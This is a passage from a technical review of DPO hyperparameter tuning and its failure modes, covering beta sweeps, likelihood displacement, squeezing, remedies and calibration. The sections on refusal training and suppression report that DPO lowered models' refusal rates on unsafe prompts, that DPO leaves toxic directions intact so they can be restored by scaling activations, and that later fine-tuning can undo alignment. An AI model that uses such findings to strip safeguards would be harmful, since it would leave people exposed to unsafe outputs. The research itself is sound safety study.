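| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | Broken output | 68.0% |

The best beta was between 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.1 in earlier recipes for these models, and halving it made results clearly worse. Liu and colleagues also found that more tokens had extreme changes in probability when beta was smaller, which probably contributes to the breakdown.

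The ranking columns matter for correction, which aims to make the reference answer more probable than the mistake. Each lower beta achieved this for more pairs. But at a beta of 0.005, the Tulu model could no longer write usable text, even though it ranked 68% of pairs correctly. Ranking accuracy on fixed answers is therefore not enough for choosing beta.

### Sweeps from 2026

On tasks with right answers, beta values around 0.1 mostly performed best in recent sweeps. *DiffCoT* (2026) describes training models on mathematical reasoning with a DPO loss and testing them on benchmarks including SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a sweep on Ministral 8B, trained to assess legal answers. Feng and Yang varied beta when they trained GPT-2 to recognise questions with the same meaning. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026),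 where the model itself judged which of its answers was better, is an exception.

| Source and model | Betas tried | Best β | Accuracy at best β | Accuracy at lowest β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiffCoT*, Llama 3 8B | 0.05–0.2 | 0.1 | 76.9% | 75.0% |
| *DiffCoT*, Qwen3-4B | 0.05–0.2 | 0.1 | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| *Building Legal Reward Models*, Ministral 8B | 0.01–0.2 | 0.1 | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| Feng and Yang, GPT-2 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.2 | 89.75% | 89.72% |
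| *Learning from Saturated Data* | 0.1–5 | 5 | 13.6% | 5.1% |

In the legal sweep, a beta of 0.01 made the model lose some of its ability to follow instructions and made its answers less concise. The learning rate was about as important. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ was too slow to reach a good result in three epochs, and 5 × 10⁻⁵ caused spikes in the gradient. The sweep used a single seed, and a later version of the model varied by about 0.6 points between seeds. The lead of beta = 0.1 over beta = 0.2, which scored 72.9%, may therefore be noise, but the 3.6-point gap between beta = 0.1 and beta = 0.01 is probably real.

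Feng and Yang's sweep is the closest of these to a correction step, but beta made almost no difference. Results at their best and worst values, 0.2 and 0.5, differed by 0.06 percentage points, or about 24 of 40,430 examples. The task has only two possible labels, so it can't show the damage that a low beta does to free text.

*Learning from Saturated Data* reports that even its best DPO run did worse than SFT, and suggests that the model's judgements were too noisy to separate good answers from bad. If so, a high beta helped by limiting how much the model learned from wrong labels, but cleaner pairs would have been a better fix.

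A lower beta can also make factual errors slightly more common. In an experiment in *The Alignment Paradox*, Mistral 7B was trained with DPO for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which were general preferences rather than corrections. Lowering beta from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the number of confident wrong answers from 1,595 to 1,701 out of 22,267 questions, an increase of about half a percentage point.

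The most thorough sweep of 2026 varied the learning rate and beta together. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 258,622 pairs from the Olmo 3 project. They tried at least nine combinations on each model, with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination beat the worst by about 295 points of Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of the time. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, but the worst combinations made the model worse than SFT alone.

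A beta of 0.01 gave the best average score over eleven benchmarks at every model size. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine combinations on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models, 0.04 was best at every size except the smallest. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best combination on one dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. Because 0.01 and 0.04 were the lowest and highest betas tested, the optimum may be below 0.01 on the first dataset and above 0.04 on UltraFeedback.

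The choice of test also affects which beta looks best. For the 4-billion-parameter model, chat benchmarks favoured a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, while tests of knowledge, reasoning and format favoured 2 × 10⁻⁶. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) retested published models based on Llama 3 8B and found a sharper disagreement between tests. The DPO model had looked like an improvement on AlpacaEval 2, but it scored 16.3% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 26.4% for the SFT model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

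Random seeds add further uncertainty. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 betas from 0.0005 to 0.1. On average across just three logic questions, Mistral 7B preferred the right answers only at betas of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen describes this as a phase transition, but a smooth curve with added noise would look much the same. The sign of the average could flip with the seed, since the positive scores were between 0.04 and 0.16 and the standard deviation between seeds at a nearby beta was about 0.13.

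Pollanen also reports that a high beta does lasting harm, but the experiment does not separate the effect of beta from that of extra training. Over five seeds, models trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored worse on logic than models trained for only 200 steps at 0.01. A run of 400 steps at 0.01, which is missing, is needed to tell whether the higher beta or the extra steps did the harm.

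### Why a value that works in one setup fails in another

Two of these studies used the same dataset, the same chat benchmark and a beta of 0.1, with very different results. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model went from 7.6 to 14.0, while Qu and colleagues' Llama 3 8B went only from 6.8 to 8.7. The models differed, and so did the amount of training. Liu and colleagues trained for three epochs in batches of 32, or about 6,000 steps, and Qu and colleagues for one epoch in batches of 128, or fewer than 500. Qu and colleagues needed a beta of 0.01 to reach 19.2. At 0.8, training was stable but the model scored 6.6, no better than before DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common advice to start at 0.1 and search between 0.05 and 0.5, a range that excludes the 0.01 that worked best for Qu and colleagues.

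Answer length can shift the useful range of beta by a factor of a hundred, because the margin adds up over the tokens. If both answers are 5,000-token chains of reasoning and beta is 0.1, a pair's weight falls to 0.1 when each token's probability has changed by about 0.2% on average. With beta at 0.001, the same drop takes a change of roughly 20 to 25%. This may be why Xu and colleagues did well with a beta that would be risky for short answers.

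Some developers average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of summing them. This divides the margin by the answer's length, so they have to multiply beta by the same factor to compensate. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 recipe uses averages and a beta of 5, which for answers of 200 tokens is equivalent to a beta of 0.025 with sums. No single conversion factor is exact if the two answers in a pair differ in length. Xu and colleagues tried betas of 2 and 10 with SimPO, a related loss that also averages over tokens but has no reference model. Both runs collapsed, but the run with a beta of 10 collapsed later and from a slightly lower peak.

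LoRA also changes the scale, because it multiplies the contribution of its add-on matrices by a fixed factor. Pollanen used a factor of 2 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the rate in Qu and colleagues' experiments. The two learning rates apply to different parameters, so neither they nor the betas used with them are directly comparable.

Beta values from language models don't carry over to other kinds of models. *MedicalDPO* (2026) applies DPO to a model that turns CT scans into PET images, with betas from 50 to 800. Higher values reduced the damage that DPO did to image quality, but even at 800 the images were worse than before DPO on all four measures.

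### Methods that change beta during training

Several methods adjust beta automatically. β-DPO, from 2024, sets it for each batch, raising it when the batch's average margin is larger than usual. ε-DPO, from 2025, sets it for each pair by estimating whether a slightly higher or lower beta would separate the two answers better. He et al. set their per-pair betas from other models' ratings before training begins, so the values can't change as training progresses. Those ratings would probably vary less in a correction set, where every rejected answer is wrong, than in general preference data.

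Qu and colleagues proposed a fourth method, LSC-DPO, which tries to stop the push on each pair from fading. After each batch with average margin $\Delta_k$, it updates beta by

$$\beta_{k+1}=\beta_k\,\exp\!\big[-\eta\,(\beta_k\Delta_k-z^*)\big]$$

where $z^*$ is a target for beta times the margin and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $z^*$ at 0.4, beta settles near $0.4/\Delta_k$, so it is 0.04 at a margin of 10 and 0.004 at a margin of 100. The weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ then stays at about 0.40. Close to the target, each update multiplies the error in $\log\beta$ by $1-\eta z^*$. The error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which here means $\eta$ below 5. In training runs, beta did track the target at moderate speeds, fluctuated at 5 and failed to track it at 8.

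Qu and colleagues compared all the methods except He and colleagues' on Llama 3 8B, training for one epoch on UltraFeedback with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for different starting betas. DPO keeps beta at its starting value throughout training.

| Starting β | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 22.7% |
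| 0.05 | 10.4% | 10.5% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 10.8% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.8 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 15.2% |

ε-DPO is most useful when the starting value is a poor one. It gained 5.2 points over DPO at 0.05 but only 0.4 at 0.01, the best fixed value. β-DPO lost 2.6 points there. On Qwen3-8B, ε-DPO beat DPO by 2.2 points and β-DPO again fell short.

LSC-DPO gained 3.5 points over the best fixed value. Lowering beta on a preset schedule between the same two values gained at most 1.1 points, so the feedback seems to matter. But 0.01 was the lowest fixed beta in the comparison, and DPO might have done better below it. LSC-DPO was also sensitive to the starting value, scoring 7.5 points lower at 0.8 than at 0.01.

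β-DPO did better in another comparison, in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), where its win rate against plain DPO was 57.6% on Llama 3.2 1B. The test used 224 prompts, so the standard error is about 3 points. Both comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, and both measure chat quality. For a small correction set, testing a few fixed values of β is probably a better use of time than trying β-DPO.

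### A tuning procedure for a small correction set

The procedure below is meant for a few hundred to a few thousand preference pairs. Some of the steps are based on judgement, and others are supported by Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, though those used much larger sets of general preferences.

**Baseline measurement (judgement).** Before DPO, the developer needs to score the SFT model on held-out prompts from the same task, including some it already gets right, and on a few unrelated tests. Scoring it twice with different sampling seeds shows roughly how much the scores vary by chance.

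In my judgement, 0.1 is a reasonable starting beta for answers of up to a few hundred tokens when the loss sums log-probabilities, since it did well in the maths and legal sweeps. For long chains of reasoning, I would start at 0.01 instead. A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is typical when all the weights are trainable, and LoRA usually needs one at least ten times higher.

**The developer should vary beta and the learning rate together (tested).** Trying three values of each, about a factor of three apart (such as betas of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3), takes nine runs. If the best result lies at the edge of the grid, the developer should extend the grid, as Mahadik and colleagues advise. They also found that the ranking of a model's own runs after about 30% of training predicts the final ranking fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on the model's size. But 30% of training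 in their experiments was 600 steps. With 500 pairs in batches of 16, an epoch has 31 steps, so finishing all nine runs is simpler.

**Validation loss is a poor basis for choosing settings (tested).** Picking the combination with the lowest validation loss scored 0.53 on average, on a scale where 0 is the best combination in the grid and 1 is the worst. Losses at different betas aren't comparable, but the loss was unreliable even among runs with the same beta. The share of pairs with a positive margin during training was a good guide for the two smallest models but a poor one for the three larger ones.

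**Logging a few quantities can reveal trouble early (mostly judgement).** Useful ones are the margin without beta, the KL divergence, the size of the gradient, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, plotted separately. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, both log-probabilities fell sharply when training collapsed. It also helps to sample answers regularly and count how many repeat themselves or reach the length limit.

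**Training should stop based on held-out errors and unrelated tasks (judgement).** About every ten steps, the developer counts how many held-out prompts the model newly gets right and how many it newly gets wrong. If 40 are newly right and 20 newly wrong, the net gain is 20 with a standard error of about $\sqrt{40+20}$, or 8, so it is unlikely to be chance. If 40 are newly right and 30 newly wrong, the net gain of 10 could easily be chance. Training should end when the net gain hasn't improved for three checks in a row, when the score on an unrelated test falls by more than a preset limit, or when broken answers become more common than they were after SFT. The developer then returns to the best checkpoint that stayed within those limits.

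Repeating the best two settings with new seeds, three each, will expose a setting that scored well only by luck, a real danger when picking the best of nine (judgement). If their scores are still close, the setting with the lower KL divergence is the safer choice. The final score should come from prompts not used in any of these decisions.

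## What can go wrong even with a sensible beta?

A DPO run can have a moderate beta and a steadily falling loss and still make the reference answer less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, and that gap widens whenever the rejected answer falls faster than the chosen one. Suppose training lowers the probability of the reference answer from 0.20 to 0.05 and that of the model's mistake from 0.50 to 0.001. The margin is

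$$\Delta=\ln\frac{0.05}{0.20}-\ln\frac{0.001}{0.50}=-1.386+6.215\approx4.83$$

With beta at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.48, which looks like progress on a training chart. The probability of the mistake has fallen almost to zero, but the total probability of answers outside the preference pair has risen from 0.30 to about 0.95.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, such as a rewording, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic on maths and reasoning problems, because few answers are correct. This holds for tasks with one short right answer, but it is a little too strong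 for worked solutions, which can be worded in many ways.

In displacement, the reference answer loses probability, whereas in the earlier example it gained probability throughout, but too slowly to keep a third answer from taking the lead.

### Displacement with a single word

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on large datasets, long answers or small models. Razin and colleagues tested DPO without any of these. They first gave each model one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt, a statement to which it had to reply with one token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

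| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
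| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

The displacement was harmless when the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, but when they meant nearly the same thing, some of the probability moved to the opposite of the chosen token. IPO, the variant with a finite target for the margin, gave similar results.

The cause is how a network scores tokens. It condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, and the token's score is the inner product of that list and the hidden embedding (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's.

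Suppose each word's list has just two entries: (2, 1) for "No", (2.5, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, 2). Adding this difference to the hidden embedding raises the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Yes" by 3. The first entry, which separates "Yes" from the two negative words, nearly cancels in the difference, and the small negative remainder favors "Yes" over "No". Once "Never" has lost most of its probability, further training in this direction can only move probability from "No" to "Yes".

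### Near-misses and shared tokens

Correction pairs often contain a near-miss, a wrong answer that matches the reference except in one place. Pal, Karkhanis and other researchers studied this case in *Smaug* (2024), assuming that the two answers differ in a single token. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, they found that under DPO the chosen answer must then lose probability after the shared opening.

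In the ticket example, the right and wrong solutions first differ at the price of a child's ticket, and both later contain the words "The total is". Suppose the model gives "total" a probability of 0.98 after the right working and 0.90 after the wrong working. The chosen half of the update raises the score of "total" in proportion to 1 − 0.98, or 0.02. The rejected half lowers it in proportion to 1 − 0.90, or 0.10. If the network represents the two contexts in nearly the same way, both changes act on the same parameters, and the net effect is to lower the score. "Total" then becomes less likely in the right answer too, even though the error was in the ticket price.

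This suggests that edit distance should predict displacement. Razin and colleagues tested that on ordinary preference data and found that it doesn't. They derived a different measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen answer and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

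The first term is large when the model represents the two answers similarly, in which case training against the rejected answer can also lower the probability of the chosen one. The second measures how much raising the probability of each token in the chosen answer also raises the probability of the others. A higher score predicts more displacement.

Researchers trained each of several models separately on five subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest CHES scores to the highest. The subsets' order by CHES score exactly matched their order by severity of displacement. With low scores, the chosen answers gained probability. Subsets selected by edit distance showed no such pattern, and in almost all of them the chosen answers gained probability.

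These results don't show that near-misses are harmless. UltraFeedback pairs come from different models and seldom differ by only one token, so they provide little evidence about a dataset in which every pair does. The researchers who planted small errors in correct solutions were concerned enough about the risk to add an SFT term.

CHES also depends on length. Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms and raises the score. A bare reference answer such as "£42", paired with a long faulty solution, would have an undesirably high score. This is another reason to write references in the model's own format and at about the same length as the rejected answers.

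### The squeezing effect

Another explanation involves only the rejected answer. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer shifts probability mainly to whatever output was most likely before, while almost everything else loses probability. They call this the squeezing effect.

The table model used earlier reproduces it. The example applies only the rejected half of a DPO update, which is SFT with its sign reversed. In one case the rejected answer is rare, and in the other it is the model's usual mistake. The changes are for one step of 0.01.

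| Answer | Rare: starting probability | Rare: change | Usual: starting probability | Usual: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.01 | −1.64% | 0.60 | −0.24% |
| Chosen | 0.10 | −0.55% | 0.10 | +0.27% |
| Most likely other answer | 0.80 | +0.15% | 0.25 | +0.42% |
| Another answer | 0.09 | −0.56% | 0.05 | +0.22% |

Rejecting a mistake the model often makes helps the chosen answer, while rejecting an answer it rarely gives harms the chosen one. This favours pairs built from the model's own frequent errors over pairs with someone else's text as the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) makes a similar point about models that read images, tying the squeeze to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. A frequent mistake loses this advantage during a run, because it becomes rare as DPO succeeds, and pushing it down further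 starts to cause the squeeze.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the log-probability of every type of answer they tracked fell, including rewordings of the chosen answer. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the token the model currently ranked highest at each position in the chosen answer. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The top-ranked tokens needn't form a sensible answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them makes a model more likely to repeat itself, and some of their DPO models did produce the same phrase over and over.

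Razin and colleagues object that this analysis leaves out half of the update. In the setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed mathematically, the answers have one token and the hidden embedding is fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen answer can't lose probability there. One can check this in the table model, where a DPO step with weight $w$ changes the chosen answer's log-probability by

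$$\eta\beta w\,\big[1-\pi(y_c)+\pi(y_r)\big]$$

which is never negative. In the rare case above, the rejected half lowers the chosen answer by 0.55%, but the chosen half raises it by 1.46%. On this view, displacement requires hidden embeddings that change during training.

Ren and Sutherland say only that the other team's conclusions "align with ours well". Ren replies more fully in a thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, arguing that raising an answer affects mostly similar answers, while the squeeze is global. The upward push on a reference answer comes from its own pair, but the rejected answers of every pair in the dataset contribute to the squeeze, and their many weak pushes can together outweigh that one strong push.

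The thesis trains a toy model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens on random sequences, half with ordinary updates and half with reversed updates of equal size. The model's probabilities become concentrated on a few tokens, whereas they would change little overall if the two kinds of update cancelled.

The experiment shows that opposite updates don't always cancel. But it used random sequences rather than pairs of answers to a shared prompt, so it doesn't show a chosen answer losing probability. The one-word experiments also produced severe displacement from a single pair, with no effects from other pairs to accumulate, so displacement doesn't require the squeeze. The squeeze may still make displacement worse in a full dataset, and it explains better than similarity does why even scrambled text, which resembles neither answer, quickly lost probability in Ren and Sutherland's runs.

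### When training to refuse made models comply

Razin and colleagues found a striking case of displacement in safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them.

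After DPO training intended only to teach refusal, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Because refusal was the only goal, a competing goal such as helpfulness can't explain the drop.

The models were already fairly safe, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO was training the models to prefer one refusal over another, as with "No" and "Never", and probability moved to answers that complied. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal had lower CHES scores. Refusal rates dropped both when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals and when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

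With a second dataset, in which people had labelled answers from a range of models, DPO raised the probability of the chosen answers and did no such damage.

A correction dataset should resemble the second case more than the first, because each pair has one right answer and one wrong one. It becomes more like the first when a checker wrongly rejects correct answers. Pairing "62" with "62°" teaches the model to prefer one right answer to another, and displacement could then favour a wrong one. The share of such pairs rises with the SFT model's accuracy, so a more accurate model is at greater risk. Sampling the answers from the model doesn't prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues saw even though they sampled their refusal pairs this way.

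### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the term. The term penalizes lowering the probabilities of both answers, however wide the gap between them. In the refusal experiment, adding it prevented the drop in refusals. Pal and colleagues use a more selective version, which leaves DPO unchanged until the chosen answer's probability falls below its starting value and then strengthens the upward push on that probability about fifty-fold.

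Razin and colleagues also filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and this raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rate fell again when they kept more. A developer with 100,000 pairs can discard 85% of them, but one with 500 would have only 75 left. The SFT term is therefore more practical for a small correction set, whose reference answers are by definition worth imitating.

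Ren and Sutherland suggest running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer rare. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers were preferred to those of a normally trained model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. The extra SFT makes sense when the rejected answers are acceptable but slightly worse than the chosen ones. When DPO is used for correction, the rejected answers are mistakes the model already makes, so they aren't rare, and the extra SFT would reinforce them.

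Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push against the rejected answer instead. They multiply its part of the margin by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

Compared with one step of DPO, one step of this loss raises the chosen answer's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $1-f$ and to the inner product of the two answers' gradients. On UltraFeedback, that inner product was positive for 71% of the test pairs. For most pairs, then, pushing down the rejected answer also lowers the chosen one, and a weaker push helps. But a smaller $f$ also shrinks the margin between the two answers, so DPO-Shift recommends keeping $f$ close to 1. Even then, the loss can fall while both answers lose probability, so the method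 reduces displacement without ruling it out.

### Penalising only the tokens that are wrong

A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps, and lowering their probability doesn't help. Focused-DPO, a 2025 method for code, concentrates training on the part of a program where correct and incorrect versions diverge. KDPO, the method for inserting single facts, does something similar by supplying the correct preceding tokens, so that shared tokens cancel.

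*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* tests a related idea in GRPO, an online method that samples several answers to each prompt. In one example, a model must count the odd primes below 30. The wrong solution lists the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it leaves out 29 and counts eight instead of nine. Ordinary GRPO penalises every token of that solution. The thesis uses hidden embeddings to find the tokens where penalising would most reduce the probability of right answers, and weakens the penalty on those tokens.

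The average score on five maths benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five comparisons with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the one comparison that ignored wrong answers, the score fell by 1.3 points, which suggests that wrong answers are useful if training penalises the right parts of them. The gains are small for benchmarks of this size, and the experiments used GRPO rather than DPO, but the problem of shared correct steps is the same in both methods.

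### Losses designed to resist displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the penalty from which DPO is derived. KL divergence belongs to a family of measures with the form

$$D_f=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

For KL divergence, $f(t)=t\ln t$, where $t$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The theory behind DPO sums this penalty over every possible answer. Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss. The loss therefore corresponds to both optimization problems, and the one with the dataset-only penalty has bad solutions.

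The function $t\ln t$ is zero at $t=1$, negative between 0 and 1, and lowest at $t=1/e$, about 0.37. Here $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its starting probability. If the penalty covers only the two answers in a pair, reducing both to 37% of their starting probability makes the penalty negative, which improves the objective. Pipano and colleagues show that whenever some answer outside the pair has at least as high a reward, every optimal solution lowers both answers to 37% or less of their starting probability. A reference answer that starts at 0.20 would end at 0.074 or below. This condition is easy to meet for a worked solution, because another correct wording can have an equally high reward. It may fail when only one short answer is right.

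To avoid this, $f$ must have its lowest point at $t=1$ or above. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. They prove that the condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient. They choose $f(t)=(\ln t)^2/2$, which gives a loss called SquaredPO. It works like DPO with a separate beta of $\beta/t$ for each answer, so if the chosen answer's probability halves, its beta doubles.

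In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts with beta at 0.01, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with the original model's. χPO is one of the methods that replace the KL divergence.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO made the summaries much worse after four epochs. SquaredPO was clearly more robust, but it won only 51% of comparisons, so its summaries were about as good as before training. The chosen answers lost probability under both methods, though less under SquaredPO. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. A developer who sees the reference answers losing probability early in a DPO run therefore has little reason to expect a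 recovery.

SquaredPO's formula discourages large increases in an answer's probability. It rewards a reference answer by $(\ln t)/t$, where $t$ is the answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. This reward peaks at $t=e$, about 2.7, and the loss penalizes any increase beyond that. For an answer that starts at 0.10, the peak is at 0.27. That may suit summaries, where many wordings are good, but correcting an error often requires a much larger increase.

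### Is the error removed or only suppressed?

Even without displacement, a model that has stopped giving a wrong answer may still be able to give it. In the theory behind DPO, the ideal model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a positive factor, so every answer that was possible remains possible. The theory also concerns only the model's outputs, so it doesn't specify what should happen to the parts of the network that produced the mistake.

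In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and other researchers compared the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after DPO had made it less toxic. They identified directions in its internal layers that promote toxic words, and found that DPO had left these almost unchanged. The model had learned small shifts elsewhere that kept its activity away from the regions that trigger those directions. The researchers restored the toxic behaviour by scaling up a few of these trigger regions. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it.

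A later analysis, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), disputes the earlier explanation of how the bypass works. In GPT-2 medium and three larger models, it attributes only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction to lower activation in toxic neurons. Most of the reduction came from small changes across many neurons, with some contributing less in a toxic direction and others contributing more in the opposite direction. This corrects the account of the mechanism, but many small offsets are still a form of suppression.

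If the old behaviour survives, later training may bring it back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models moved back quickly towards their pretraining behaviour when trained on a little opposing data, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. Those experiments mainly used SFT. Opposing data may not be necessary, since Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which SFT on apparently harmless examples undid safety training.

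Toxicity is a broad habit learned from a huge amount of text, so it may be harder to remove than a mistake like forgetting a discount in a ticket problem. These studies also don't examine a correction step for factual or mathematical errors. Still, a developer can easily test whether a mistake has only been suppressed and could return. They can reword the corrected prompts, sample many answers instead of one, and repeat the test after any later fine-tuning.

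### Does the model still know when it is wrong?

A corrected model will still make some mistakes, and its confidence can help a developer catch them. *Know When You're Wrong* compares how SFT, GRPO and DPO affect confidence in Qwen3 4B Instruct. For classification tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For maths and trivia, the model writes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

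The study uses two measures that can move in different directions. Calibration error sorts answers into ten equal groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages over seven benchmarks were:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
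|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the study's summary, DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. AUROC did get worse, but calibration error improved, mostly because accuracy rose. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DPO model's confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, although accuracy in those groups ranged from 76% to 96%. If a model is always certain, its calibration error is roughly the share of answers it gets wrong, so the error falls as accuracy rises. The original model was just as overconfident, so DPO neither caused nor fixed the problem.

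Almost all of the fall in average AUROC comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Across the other six benchmarks, the gains and losses nearly cancel. The GSM8K drop is itself uncertain, because the DPO model got only about 80 of those problems wrong.

SFT's advantage is much larger and appears on every benchmark, as the difference between the two losses would suggest. Suppose a question is ambiguous and 80% of the training labels say "Yes". The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8. Under DPO, the ideal ratio between two labels that start out equally likely is $4^{1/\beta}$. With beta at 1, the ratio is 4 to 1, which also gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8. With beta at 0.05, the value in this study, the ratio is about a trillion to one. If training runs long enough, an ordinary beta therefore makes the model nearly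 certain of an answer that only 80% of the labels support.

The experiment doesn't reproduce a correction step. DPO started from the instruction-tuned model, not the SFT model. The rejected answers were the random labels and empty strings described earlier, so the model never trained against its own mistakes. Training against them might teach it more about where it goes wrong, or make it confident in new errors like those DPO introduced in database queries.

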